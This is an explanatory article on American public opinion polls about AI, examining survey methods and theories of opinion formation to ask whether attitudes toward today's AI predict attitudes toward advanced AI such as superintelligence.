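# Public attitudes toward AI and what they reveal about attitudes toward advanced AI

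## What is being predicted, and from what

Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are the general public's favorable and unfavorable views of AI, as opposed to those of the engineers who build it or the officials who regulate it. Researchers have surveyed these attitudes since at least 2014. The results are of interest partly because they may help predict how the public will react to living with machines as capable as people, or more capable, if companies build them.

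Two polls show why it is harder than it looks to predict attitudes toward advanced AI from attitudes toward AI in general. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, asked US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Pew did not mention machines that exceed human ability. In the autumn of 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette described such machines to 2,000 US adults. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports that 64% said either that nobody should ever develop them or that nobody should do so before confirming that they are safe and controllable.

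Pew's 52% describes how people feel about technology they already have at home and at work, while Bryson Gillette's 64% describes the policy they want for technology that did not exist when they were asked. Both figures may reflect the same attitude, but neither shows how many people hold both views, what either group will think once the technology exists, or whether the issue will affect anyone's vote.

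### AI as pollsters word it

*Current AI* means the AI systems in use at the time of a survey. Pew's question wording, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), doesn't define AI, so respondents decide which systems count. Pew gave an explanation only in the first round, in November 2021, when it said that AI programs learn tasks that people typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. A respondent in 2026 is probably thinking of a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reported that in a separate survey of 5,119 adults that February, about half used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily. About a third had a smart speaker, and smaller shares had a doorbell or thermostat with AI features.

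The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe described AI to respondents in more detail. YouGov interviewed 2,000 US adults for their survey in June 2018 (Zhang and Dafoe 2019). Respondents first read that AI refers to computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence, and do so without explicit human instructions (Center for the Governance of AI, *General attitudes toward AI*). Each respondent then saw five present-day applications, chosen at random from a list of fourteen that included translation, image classification and disease diagnosis, so that no single application would influence everyone's answers.

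*Advanced AI* is the umbrella term for AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks. Pollsters have used several names for it, and the height of the bar varies a good deal:

- *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. YouGov's *But not too intelligent*, an article on British opinion, has a broader gloss: any intellectual task that a human or an animal can perform.
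- *High-level machine intelligence* is the term Zhang and Dafoe put to the public. In Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, it means machines that outperform the median human at almost every task of economic relevance today. Researchers who surveyed AI experts in 2016 set a stricter test, under which machines had to beat all humans at all tasks.
- *Expert-level AI*, in Bryson Gillette's survey, pursues complex goals on its own and performs as well as skilled experts across a wide range of work. The firm's examples included running a research project from start to finish and carrying out a multi-year business plan.
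- *Superintelligence*, which Bryson Gillette called "superhuman AI", far exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. The firm's examples included improving its own capabilities and outmaneuvering human organizations.

A machine could pass Zhang and Dafoe's test and still be far less capable than a specialist doctor. So if a later survey about expert-level AI found less support than theirs did, that alone would not mean that anyone had changed their mind.

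The boundary between current and advanced AI also changes over time. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe illustrated high-level machine intelligence with the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent would ask a customer. Chatbots now ask such questions, so the same example would describe something partly familiar to the public today.

Some pollsters leave their terms undefined. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a US research group, asked Americans when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive, and left them to interpret the terms themselves. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports median answers of two years, five years and five years, respectively. Many people may think that general ability comes well before human-level ability, but it is at least as likely that some had never considered the matter and gave a number only because they were asked. Survey researchers call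 an answer made up on the spot, with no settled view behind it, a *non-attitude*.

A definition long enough to be clear can also influence people's answers. Bryson Gillette told respondents that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that critics warned of "extreme risks" while proponents promised "enormous benefits". The 64% figure comes from people who had just read this description. A shorter or blander description might have produced a different number.

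### Attitudes, and how a poll measures them

The psychologists Eagly and Chaiken defined an attitude in 1993 as a psychological tendency to evaluate a particular entity with some degree of favor or disfavor. Because an attitude is always toward a particular thing, people may hold separate attitudes toward "AI in daily life" and "superhuman AI", even though both are called AI. Eagly and Chaiken also distinguished the inner tendency from the responses that express it, and pollsters observe only the responses.

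Those responses can be thoughts, feelings or actions, which may not agree with one another. In *What Does the Public Think About AI*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that 88% of the questions in a database of AI opinion surveys from 2014 to 2023 concerned what people think or believe about AI, while 7% concerned behavior and 4% concerned emotions. Anyone who wants to predict behavior is therefore working mostly from evidence about thoughts and beliefs.

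A poll estimates what a whole population thinks from the answers of one or two thousand people, sometimes more. In a *probability sample*, everyone in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so a statistician can calculate how far chance alone may have pushed the result from the truth. Pew recruits its panel at random and interviews some members by telephone. In an *opt-in panel*, volunteers sign up with a polling company, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to join. Pollsters using either method then *weight* the answers. If young men make up 5% of the sample but 10% of the population, each young man's answer counts double. For the poll in CBS News (2026), CBS and YouGov weighted by gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting can correct only for traits the pollster has measured. People who enjoy filling in online surveys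 may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, which could matter a great deal in a poll about AI.

The *margin of error* measures the uncertainty that comes from random sampling. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin at 95% confidence is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). For the 3,488 adults in Pew's June survey, the formula gives 1.7 percentage points. Pew reports 1.8 because weighting adds some uncertainty. For the 2,064 adults in the CBS poll, the formula gives 2.2, and CBS reports 2.7. Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample, but for 2,000 interviews it reports 2.2, which is the formula's value with no adjustment for weighting, so its true margin is probably wider. The firm says it selected all its respondents at random, through text messages and a panel. Random selection from a panel yields a probability sample of the country only if the panel's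 members were also recruited at random.

Sampling standards are uneven across the field. Of the 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with some quota or adjustment, and 43% used online samples with neither.

Poll results depend on how questions are worded, and the margin of error doesn't account for this. According to Idaho Business Review's *Americans hold favorable views on AI benefits despite concerns* (2026), the polling firm HarrisX found that 56% of more than 2,000 US voters had a favorable view of what AI can offer, and 36% had an unfavorable one. Less than a month before that article appeared, Pew had found that only 9% of adults were more excited than concerned. The advocacy group Build American AI paid for the HarrisX poll, which is a reason to read the questions closely but does not make the answers false.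 HarrisX asked voters about the benefits of AI, while Pew asked all adults to weigh excitement against concern and let them say they felt both equally, as 37% did. A person could honestly have a favorable view of AI's benefits and still be among the 52% in Pew's survey who were more concerned than excited.

Some sponsors have the opposite interest. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's results as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

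Most of this evidence is American. Dreksler and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of studies in their database set out to measure the opinions of US adults in general. They warned against applying findings from one country to another, because people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States or Britain. Figures given here without a country are American and may not hold elsewhere.

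### From opinion to backlash

Two people who oppose the same thing can differ in how strongly they oppose it and in how much they care about it compared with other issues. Pollsters measure the strength, called *intensity*, by offering "strongly" and "somewhat" as separate answers. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans about building a new AI data center, a warehouse of computers that run AI, in their area. Overall, 49% were against it and 21% in favor, a ratio of a little over two to one. These totals alone would lead a politician to underestimate the opposition, because among people with strong views the ratio was more than four to one, with 31% strongly against and 7% strongly in favor.

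*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues, especially when they vote. Somebody may strongly oppose a data center and still rank it below rent, crime and the price of food. Researchers usually measure salience with an open question about the most important problem facing the country. But Good Authority, a political science publication, notes that there is no universally accepted method, and that some researchers doubt whether the importance people state in surveys predicts their votes. The open question also draws answers about what is going wrong at the moment, so an issue can matter to voters for years and hardly appear in the answers while it seems under control.

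*Backlash* is opposition expressed through action: votes, laws, blocked projects, boycotts or protest. Under this definition, a hostile poll is a possible warning of backlash but doesn't count as backlash itself. The observable signs can be roughly ranked, from those that require the least from the people involved to those with the greatest consequences.

| Sign | What to look for | What it leaves open |
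|---|---|---|
| Poll answers | Majorities against AI, many of them strongly | Whether anyone will act |
| Stated priority | People who name AI, unprompted, as a top national problem | Whether their votes follow |
| Protest and boycott | Marches, petitions, canceled subscriptions | How many others agree with the participants |
| Blocked projects | A council that refuses a data center | Whether residents objected to AI or to noise and electricity bills |
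| Votes | Candidates who win or lose over their position on AI | Whether AI decided the result |
| Enacted law | Statutes that restrict how companies build or use AI | Whether public pressure produced them |

Signs further down the table are harder to dismiss as idle talk, but also harder to trace to public opinion. Legislators sometimes regulate a technology because experts or rival companies asked them to, while most voters pay no attention. A restrictive law is therefore, on its own, rather weak evidence that public opinion caused it.

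### Three inferences

A forecaster who uses a poll on today's AI to predict backlash against advanced AI has to make three inferences, and each can fail even if the other two hold.

One prediction is from people's views of current AI to the views of advanced AI that they hold today. *Transfer* is the degree to which their views of current AI predict their views of advanced AI. Imagine a nurse who likes the program that writes up her notes and thinks that nobody should build a superintelligence. She could easily count as excited on Pew's question. Suppose that she still objects when a company announces a superintelligence, and votes for the candidate who promises to shut it down. Her answer to a question about superintelligence would have predicted both actions, but her opinion of the note-taking program would not have. Only a survey that asks the same people about both current AI and superintelligence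 can show how common people like her are.

Another inference uses people's current answers about a hypothetical machine to predict how they will react once it exists. A retired teacher might dislike chatbots and tell a pollster that he also dislikes the idea of an AI that diagnoses illness as well as a specialist. Ten years later, such a system finds a tumor that his doctor missed, and he joins a campaign to make insurers pay for it. His views of current and advanced AI matched when he was polled, and he later acted on his opinion, but by then it had changed. Opinions can also shift toward alarm, as the late 2024 essay *Current attitudes toward AI provide little data relevant to attitudes toward AGI* argued. No poll can test this inference before the machine exists. The closest substitutes are surveys that repeat a question as AI improves, and records of what people said about earlier technologies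 before and after they had them.

The last inference is from opinion to political action. A shop owner might dislike the AI she knows, dislike the idea of superintelligence, and still dislike it after it appears, yet vote on taxes at every election. A forecaster could read her opinions correctly at each stage and still be wrong to expect a backlash from her. Dreksler and colleagues caution that a lack of support for AI does not show how likely people are to let that attitude affect their political behavior, or even their daily habits. Evidence of political action has to come from ballots, council decisions and statutes.

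## The case for and against inferring from present attitudes

Seth Herd's essay *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* argues against inferring attitudes toward AGI from attitudes toward today's AI. He published it in late 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where many contributors worry about advanced AI. Herd called the essay "somewhat dashed off" and offered no data, but several steps in his argument are claims about how people form opinions, which social scientists have studied for decades.

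Herd modeled the argument on an earlier essay by Thane Ruthenis, who had claimed that existing AI systems are almost irrelevant to the problem of making AGI safe, because they lack the properties that make AGI worrying. Herd half agreed, and thought that something similar was true of public opinion. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. People rarely picture a superhuman intelligence that has goals and agency, meaning the capacity to act in the world on its own account. Those who do picture one usually find it highly concerning.
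2. People are bad at imagining hypothetical situations, and they are shortsighted. Most of those who dismiss the danger simply don't expect real AGI soon enough to bother thinking about it.
3. Chatbots don't correct the picture. One might expect them to, since people see faces in clouds and attribute intentions to their pets. But a chatbot does nothing while nobody is talking to it and has no lasting goals, so people can admire its intelligence without fearing it.
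4. A machine that visibly had agency, competence and persistence would be evidence of a kind that no description can supply. A few people would take fright and tell their friends, and alarm could spread within weeks, as it did over COVID-19.

Herd expected the trigger to be *language model agents*, programs that use a chatbot's underlying model to carry out tasks by themselves. He thought people would find them creepily human-like while they were still too incompetent to be dangerous. He also mentioned failed mischief by such agents, and job losses. The third step describes the chatbots of 2024 much better than it describes an agent that works unattended for hours.

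In a footnote, Herd conceded that attitudes toward current AI are some evidence of attitudes toward real AGI, "but not much". His argument still relies on present attitudes toward imagined AGI, since these are the basis of its first step, the only one that gives a reason to expect alarm rather than delight. The second step weakens this support, because if people imagine hypothetical machines badly, their horror at an imagined AGI may be as poor a guide to how they would react to a real one as their calm about chatbots.

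### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Another claim in the essay is in tension with the first step. Herd, who warned that he might be misremembering, cited a remark by Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who campaigns about the risk of human extinction. Leahy had said that AI researchers scoff at that risk, while ordinary people are appalled to hear that anyone is building machines smarter than humans. Herd explained that researchers think of existing systems, whereas the public thinks of AI from fiction, which does have agency and goals.

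If so, lay people already picture roughly the right thing, and their answers to polls about superintelligence may be quite informative. Herd partly recognized this when he wrote that such people would feel more urgency but keep the same beliefs once they saw that the AI of science fiction had arrived. His argument for a dramatic change of belief therefore applies mainly to experts and others who know current AI well. For the rest of the public, a poll on superintelligence could correctly measure the direction of opinion today and still badly underestimate the issue's future salience, or how much people will come to care about it.

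The two claims are compatible if what people picture depends on a question's wording. The same person may think of a chatbot when asked about "AI in daily life" and a robot from a film when asked about "machines smarter than us." Polls with the first wording would then reveal little about attitudes toward AGI, and polls with the second would reveal much more.

The public evidently has no single picture of AI, from science fiction or anywhere else. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans on Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, which metaphor best describes how AI works. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into twenty groups. Some respondents compared AI to a tool or a library, which have no purposes of their own, while others compared it to a thief or a god, which do.

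Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score each metaphor for human-likeness and warmth. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, and more human-like metaphors tended to go with more trust in AI. This counts against Herd's expectation that human-like machines will unsettle people, but doesn't refute it, because the question about how AI works prompts people to describe a mechanism, and a friendly manner is different from having goals.

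The contrast between experts and lay people is also less clear than Leahy's remark suggests. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), both groups describe AI in human-like terms such as "capable of learning". *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) points out that when Pew surveyed the public and AI experts, it didn't ask how respondents define AI, so the results can't show whether the two groups were judging the same thing.

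### Answers without settled opinions

Herd accepts that people have real opinions about AI but argues that these opinions are about today's systems rather than advanced AI. In 1964, the American political scientist Philip Converse raised the more radical possibility that many survey answers are "non-attitudes", given by people who have no real opinion on the question. His evidence in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* came from interviews that put the same policy questions to the same Americans up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people were on the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random.

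Converse explained this with his "black and white" model, in which one group has a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If the first group's share is *s*, the proportion who take the same side both times is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 0.65, or thirteen in twenty, gives *s* = 0.30, so on a typical question only about three people in ten would have had a real opinion.

Converse thought the others were guessing, not changing their minds, because answers from the first interview predicted those in the third just as well as answers from the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers from the second interview would have been the better guide. The model fit almost perfectly on one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electrical power. It fit somewhat less well on other questions,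 which Converse attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds.

Like the housing and power question, superintelligence is abstract and remote from daily life, and many respondents have probably never considered it before the interviewer calls. Education may not help much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots, draws on this literature and warns that even sophisticated people may lack stable opinions on questions they have not considered before. On Converse's account, most people would have no opinion to change when AGI arrives, and today's percentages would be of little use in predicting which way they will go.

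Other scholars, including the political scientist Christopher Achen, blamed the questions instead. They argued that people have stable attitudes but struggle to translate them into the vague language of a questionnaire. Converse had already tried to check this by picking out people who had talked about an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much more stable, so the questions worked for people who cared about the issue. He called such people the *issue public* for a topic. None of the eight issue publics he mapped included a clear majority of the electorate, and he thought that only their members changed votes or wrote to newspapers over the issue. This is a reason to look separately at the minority who already follow AI.

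But Converse also found that some attitudes were stable. In his data, party loyalty was far more stable than any policy opinion, and people answered questions about the treatment of Black Americans more consistently than questions about foreign aid. He argued that people have lasting feelings about groups they can see, even when they have no view on policy. A voter with no opinion on licensing rules for AI might still have a lasting dislike of the companies that build it, or of AI itself if it seems to be a rival kind of being. Converse studied only human groups, so applying his explanation to AI goes beyond his evidence.

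Converse's account of the 1960 election is relevant to Herd's fourth step. Almost the entire population learned that the Democratic candidate, John F. Kennedy, was Catholic, and this influenced even the least politically sophisticated Protestants and Catholics. Converse suspected that more complicated information could not have spread so fast. News that a new machine can do everyone's job might therefore spread faster than an argument about whether it has persistent goals.

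### Answers drawn from mixed feelings

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both explanations of the unstable answers. They argued that most people have a collection of partly conflicting *considerations*, or reasons for favoring one side or the other, rather than one fixed opinion on an issue or none at all. In their account, people answer a question by averaging whichever considerations come to mind. Which ones do depends partly on chance, but those people have thought about recently are more likely to.

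One of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically favored more government spending in May because of a crisis in education, but in June wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and never mentioned schools. Zaller and Feldman also cited a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked about American reporters in Russia, presumably because that question brought fairness to mind.

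Interviews from May and June 1987 about jobs, public services and aid to Black Americans give some indication of how common such conflict is. Interviewers asked some respondents what had gone through their minds as they answered, and between 36% and 48% of them, depending on the issue, showed signs of being torn. Other respondents had to talk about both sides before answering, and roughly 75% of them showed such signs. Stopping to think seems to bring out conflict that an ordinary poll misses.

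On this theory, unstable answers don't prove that people have no opinion. Suppose seven in ten of a woman's considerations about AI are unfavorable, and each time a pollster calls, she picks three at random and answers with the majority. She'll give an unfavorable answer about 78% of the time, and the same answer on two occasions about 66% of the time, close to Converse's thirteen in twenty (65%). A population of people like her, some leaning one way and some the other, would look almost as inconsistent as one in which seven people in ten answer by tossing a coin.

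The difference between the two populations matters a great deal for forecasting, because the coin-tossers have nothing that could carry over to advanced AI. The woman has a definite leaning, and the arrival of AGI could change her answers in two ways. It could give her new considerations, which might change her leaning for good, or it could remind her of fears she already has, in which case her answers would probably drift back once the news coverage faded. A frightening demonstration could therefore produce a jump in the polls without much lasting change in what people think, a possibility that Herd's essay doesn't address.

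Zaller extended the theory in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, arguing that people acquire many of their considerations from politicians and other elites. If so, reactions to AGI would depend heavily on what elites told the public about it. Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), he still thought the core of the model was sound, but said he had given too little weight to opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that people may be unable to express in a survey. His examples were racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. If fear of intelligent machines is similar, it may exist before any politician takes it up, and polls may partly miss it.

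### One feeling about many technologies

Someone who has no considered view of superintelligence may still have a feeling about it. The *affect heuristic* is the mental shortcut of judging a thing by one's overall sense that it is good or bad. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, traced it partly to a mismatch between how risk and benefit are actually related and how people judge them. Very beneficial activities may be risky or safe, but people usually forbid activities that are risky and useless, so risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. People instead judge riskier things to be less beneficial. Those who like a technology tend to judge its benefits as high and its risks as low, and those who dislike it do the reverse.

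Finucane and others tested whether feeling causes this pattern by giving people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, but not both. Those who read that the benefits were high judged the risks to be lower, though they had learned nothing about the risks. Information about risk changed judgments of benefit in the same way. The link between the two judgments was stronger when time pressure gave people less chance to reason.

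Expertise doesn't remove the effect. British toxicologists rated chemicals as good or bad, then judged the risk of exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. All those risks should have been about equally low, yet 95 of 97 toxicologists judged the chemicals they disliked to be riskier.

Such feelings can persist after a correction. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people learned pleasant or unpleasant meanings for Chinese characters and came to prefer the characters with pleasant meanings. Their preferences didn't change when the experimenters then told them that the true meanings were neutral words such as "desk". By analogy, someone who dislikes "AI" because of a useless customer service bot might keep disliking whatever companies call AI next, however differently it works.

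All this suggests that feelings about current AI carry over to advanced AI, within limits. People attach the feeling to a mental image, so it carries over only if chatbots and superintelligence bring related images to mind. Such feelings also seem to matter most when people know little about the subject. Financial analysts judged unfamiliar stocks by a general impression, and rated the ones they liked as both safer and more profitable. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risks. Advanced AI is unfamiliar now, so a general feeling about AI should strongly influence views of it, but that influence may weaken as people gain experience with it.

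Opinion can still change under the affect heuristic. When one feeling governs many judgments, an event that changes the feeling should change all of them together. People also pay little attention to how likely an outcome is when it arouses strong emotion. If a dramatic incident made people dread AI, telling them that disaster was improbable might do little to calm them.

Broader outlooks may be harder to shift. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024. The panel was matched to the census but was not a probability sample. People's worry about AI was related to their general trust in science and to whether they put precaution or unrestricted innovation first. Palm and colleagues also cite earlier work in which support for uses of AI depended strongly on "techno-skepticism", measured with statements such as "new technologies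 are more about profits than about improving lives", and another study in which people who trusted the scientists involved were more supportive of AI development.

A person's distrust of new technology probably predates chatbots and may well outlast them. If it influences her views of both current and advanced AI, her answer about one will help predict her answer about the other. But a shared cause doesn't mean that one view influences the other, so growing fond of a chatbot might not reduce her distrust of superintelligence.

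### Observations that would favor each side

The two positions lead to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| What researchers can observe | Favors inferring from present attitudes | Favors skepticism |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's views of current and advanced AI | High correlation | Low correlation |
| The same person's answers to one question, months apart | Mostly on the same side | Little better than chance |
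| Changes in wording or question order | Shifts of a few points | Large swings, or a reversed majority |
| Reactions to striking new capabilities | A flat trend or slow drift | A sharp and lasting change |
| Behavior | Answers predict petitions, purchases and votes | Answers predict nothing people do |

A low correlation may mean that people hold separate, settled views of chatbots and superintelligence, or that their answers are partly random. Randomness lowers the correlation according to a standard formula: *observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)*, where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't noise. If reliability is 0.6 for the question on current AI and 0.4 for the one on superintelligence, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.49. Researchers can correct for this if they ask each question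 more than once. Zaller and Feldman distrusted such corrections because the corrections assume that people have a fixed "true attitude", which is the point in dispute.

A high correlation between the two views supports only the first inference. The affect heuristic would produce that correlation today, while advanced AI is unfamiliar, even if the views later diverged as they did for the analysts' stocks.

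Flat national trends are also weaker evidence of stable attitudes than they seem, because random answers cancel out across a large sample. *Attitudes toward artificial general intelligence* describes a repeated survey of American adults from 2021 to 2023. Throughout, respondents agreed more strongly that AGI was possible than that anyone should build it, and mostly disagreed that it should have the same rights as a human being. This ranking could have held even if many individuals had changed their minds. A flat trend could also mean that people had been picturing AGI from the start. In that case, new capabilities would change how urgently they want action, and a poll that measures only support or opposition would miss that change.

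## What people think of the AI they know

Most Americans who take a side on AI are negative about it, but how many take a side depends largely on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Forty percent expected a negative impact, 16% a positive one and 31% equal amounts of both, while 13% were unsure. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% said bad and 42% good.

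Both opposition and support look much higher in October, but the two answers in the ABC poll add up to 99%, so it evidently gave people little opportunity to choose a position in between. An NBC News poll reported in The Washington Times (2026) and a Fox News poll, both of registered voters, differ from each other in the same way.

| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Everyone else |
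|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | Impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| NBC News, in The Washington Times | February 27–March 3 | 1,000 voters | Their view of AI | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Fox News | April 17–20 | 1,001 voters | Their opinion of AI | 54% | 43% | 3% |
| ABC News | October 9–13 | 2,545 adults | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |

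If the people in Pew's last column had been forced to choose and the overall result had matched ABC's, they would have split about 26 to 17 in AI's favor. The comparison is weak because one question is about the next 20 years and the other is about AI as it is now, but it is still a reason not to assume that undecided people oppose AI.

Polls that offer a middle answer agree closely. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, 9% thought the reverse, and 52% thought it did equal amounts of each. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 39% of 1,320 adult citizens interviewed in June and July expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years.

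Many of those in the middle have mixed feelings, as Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict. In March, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in separate questions how concerned and how excited they were about AI. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction*, 80% were at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens choose as many feelings as they liked from a list, 54% picked "cautious" and 47% picked "concerned".

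Americans' answers about the speed of AI development hardly vary with the wording of the question. Pew found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing "too quickly". YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) put the figure at 65% around the start of June. In late September, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel, and Boston 25 News reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". This is probably the firmest finding about American opinion on AI in 2026, but it measures something narrower than dislike, since a person who enjoys using AI may still want schools and courts to have more time to adapt.

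### Bad for society, less bad for me

People judge AI's effect on themselves less harshly than its effect on society. In Pew's February survey, 31% expected AI to affect them negatively and 23% positively. The margin against AI was 8 points, compared with 24 points for its effect on society. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them and 49% said it was bad.

The belief that misfortune happens to others may be part of the explanation, but two surveys suggest that something else explains more. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Of these, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. Because the average American is somebody else, optimism about oneself can't account for the 14-point difference.

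The Fox News poll in April asked whether AI helps or hurts in several areas:

| Area | Hurts | Helps | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's privacy | 63% | 13% | 23% |
| US job creation | 56% | 21% | 21% |
| The national economy | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| People's daily lives | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| Their own personal lives | 30% | 26% | 43% |

The margin against AI is 4 points for voters' own daily lives and 5 points for other people's, but far wider for jobs and privacy. Voters seem to distinguish less between themselves and others than between everyday life, where AI is sometimes useful, and the economy or job market, where they expect damage.

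These judgments can both be correct. AI could make work easier for most employees while a minority lose their jobs, and everyone could truthfully say that society was worse off and that most people they knew were fine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar pattern among workers in a September poll of 2,051 adults. More of them expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

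People also have better evidence about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society, for which they have to rely on news reports and what they hear from others. Pew found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so that 30% is roughly six in ten users. But people don't seem to generalize much from their own good experiences. In the ABC poll, only 20% saw a "big chance" that AI would make people more productive, and 38% saw little or no chance, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A "big chance" is a higher bar than Pew's, since Pew's 30% includes people who said chatbots helped "a little".

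The gap nearly disappears among the most hostile respondents. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 15% called it extremely bad for them personally, while 2% and 3%, respectively, called it extremely good. The 15% is probably a better guide to backlash than the 57%, because people who think a technology is hurting them have a stronger motive to act.

### Using AI without trusting it

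About 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Pew's figure is lower, at 49%, probably because Pew asked whether people use chatbots, while Rutgers counted anyone who had ever tried any of several tools. Use has grown while opinions of AI have become more negative.

The usual evidence that people distrust AI is a question from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) about how often they feel able to trust information from AI. In March, 76% answered "only some of the time" or "hardly ever", and 21% gave one of the two more trusting answers. These answers may not conflict much with people's use of AI, though the computer scientist Chetan Jaiswal calls the contradiction between use and trust "striking" in BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools*. Chatbots make mistakes, so "only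 some of the time" is a fair description of a tool whose answers need checking, and people can use such a tool regularly while doubting many of its answers.

Pollsters also ask about the people in charge of AI, whom a user can distrust without avoiding the product. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use it responsibly. Pew also found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In the ABC poll, two-thirds said the government was not doing enough, so many of those who doubt it may want it to regulate AI but expect it to do too little.

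People don't always freely choose to use AI. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines automatically place above their results. Among employed adults, 38% used chatbots for tasks at work, some perhaps because a manager expected it.

Finally, the Rutgers survey found that Americans are far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it as a tool. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press, regularly uses AI to create assignments but is deeply concerned about its effects on children. A pollster could learn very little about the rules she wants for AI from the fact that she uses it. Discomfort with AI decisions may be a better guide to attitudes toward advanced AI than current use is, since advanced AI would presumably make many more decisions on its own.

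### What people fear

In the ABC poll, people rated the risk of several possible consequences of AI. The largest share, 73%, saw a high risk that AI would break into secure computer systems. Smaller majorities saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs (65%), leave people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%) or increase economic inequality (54%). A third saw a high risk of human extinction.

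In every poll on the question, far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* reports that in June 71% expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years, while 5% expected more. Gallup asked about ten years, and 79% expected fewer. In the September CBS poll, people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Fear for jobs may drive the general attitude. It could equally be the affect heuristic, in which a general dislike of AI makes every bad outcome seem more likely.

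ABC News did not report on misinformation as a risk, so where it ranks is unclear, but many people worry about it. *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters in late February and early March, found that 80% were extremely or very concerned that AI was eroding trust in what people see and hear in the news and on social media. Yet 60% felt confident that they could tell when something was made with AI, another case of people worrying less about themselves than about everyone.

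Privacy is a comparable worry. Pew found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected AI to make it more secure.

Hopes are fewer and weaker. In the ABC poll, the most popular hope was that AI would make everyday tasks easier, and only 34% saw a big chance of that. Just 13% saw a big chance that AI would create many new jobs.

### Who worries more

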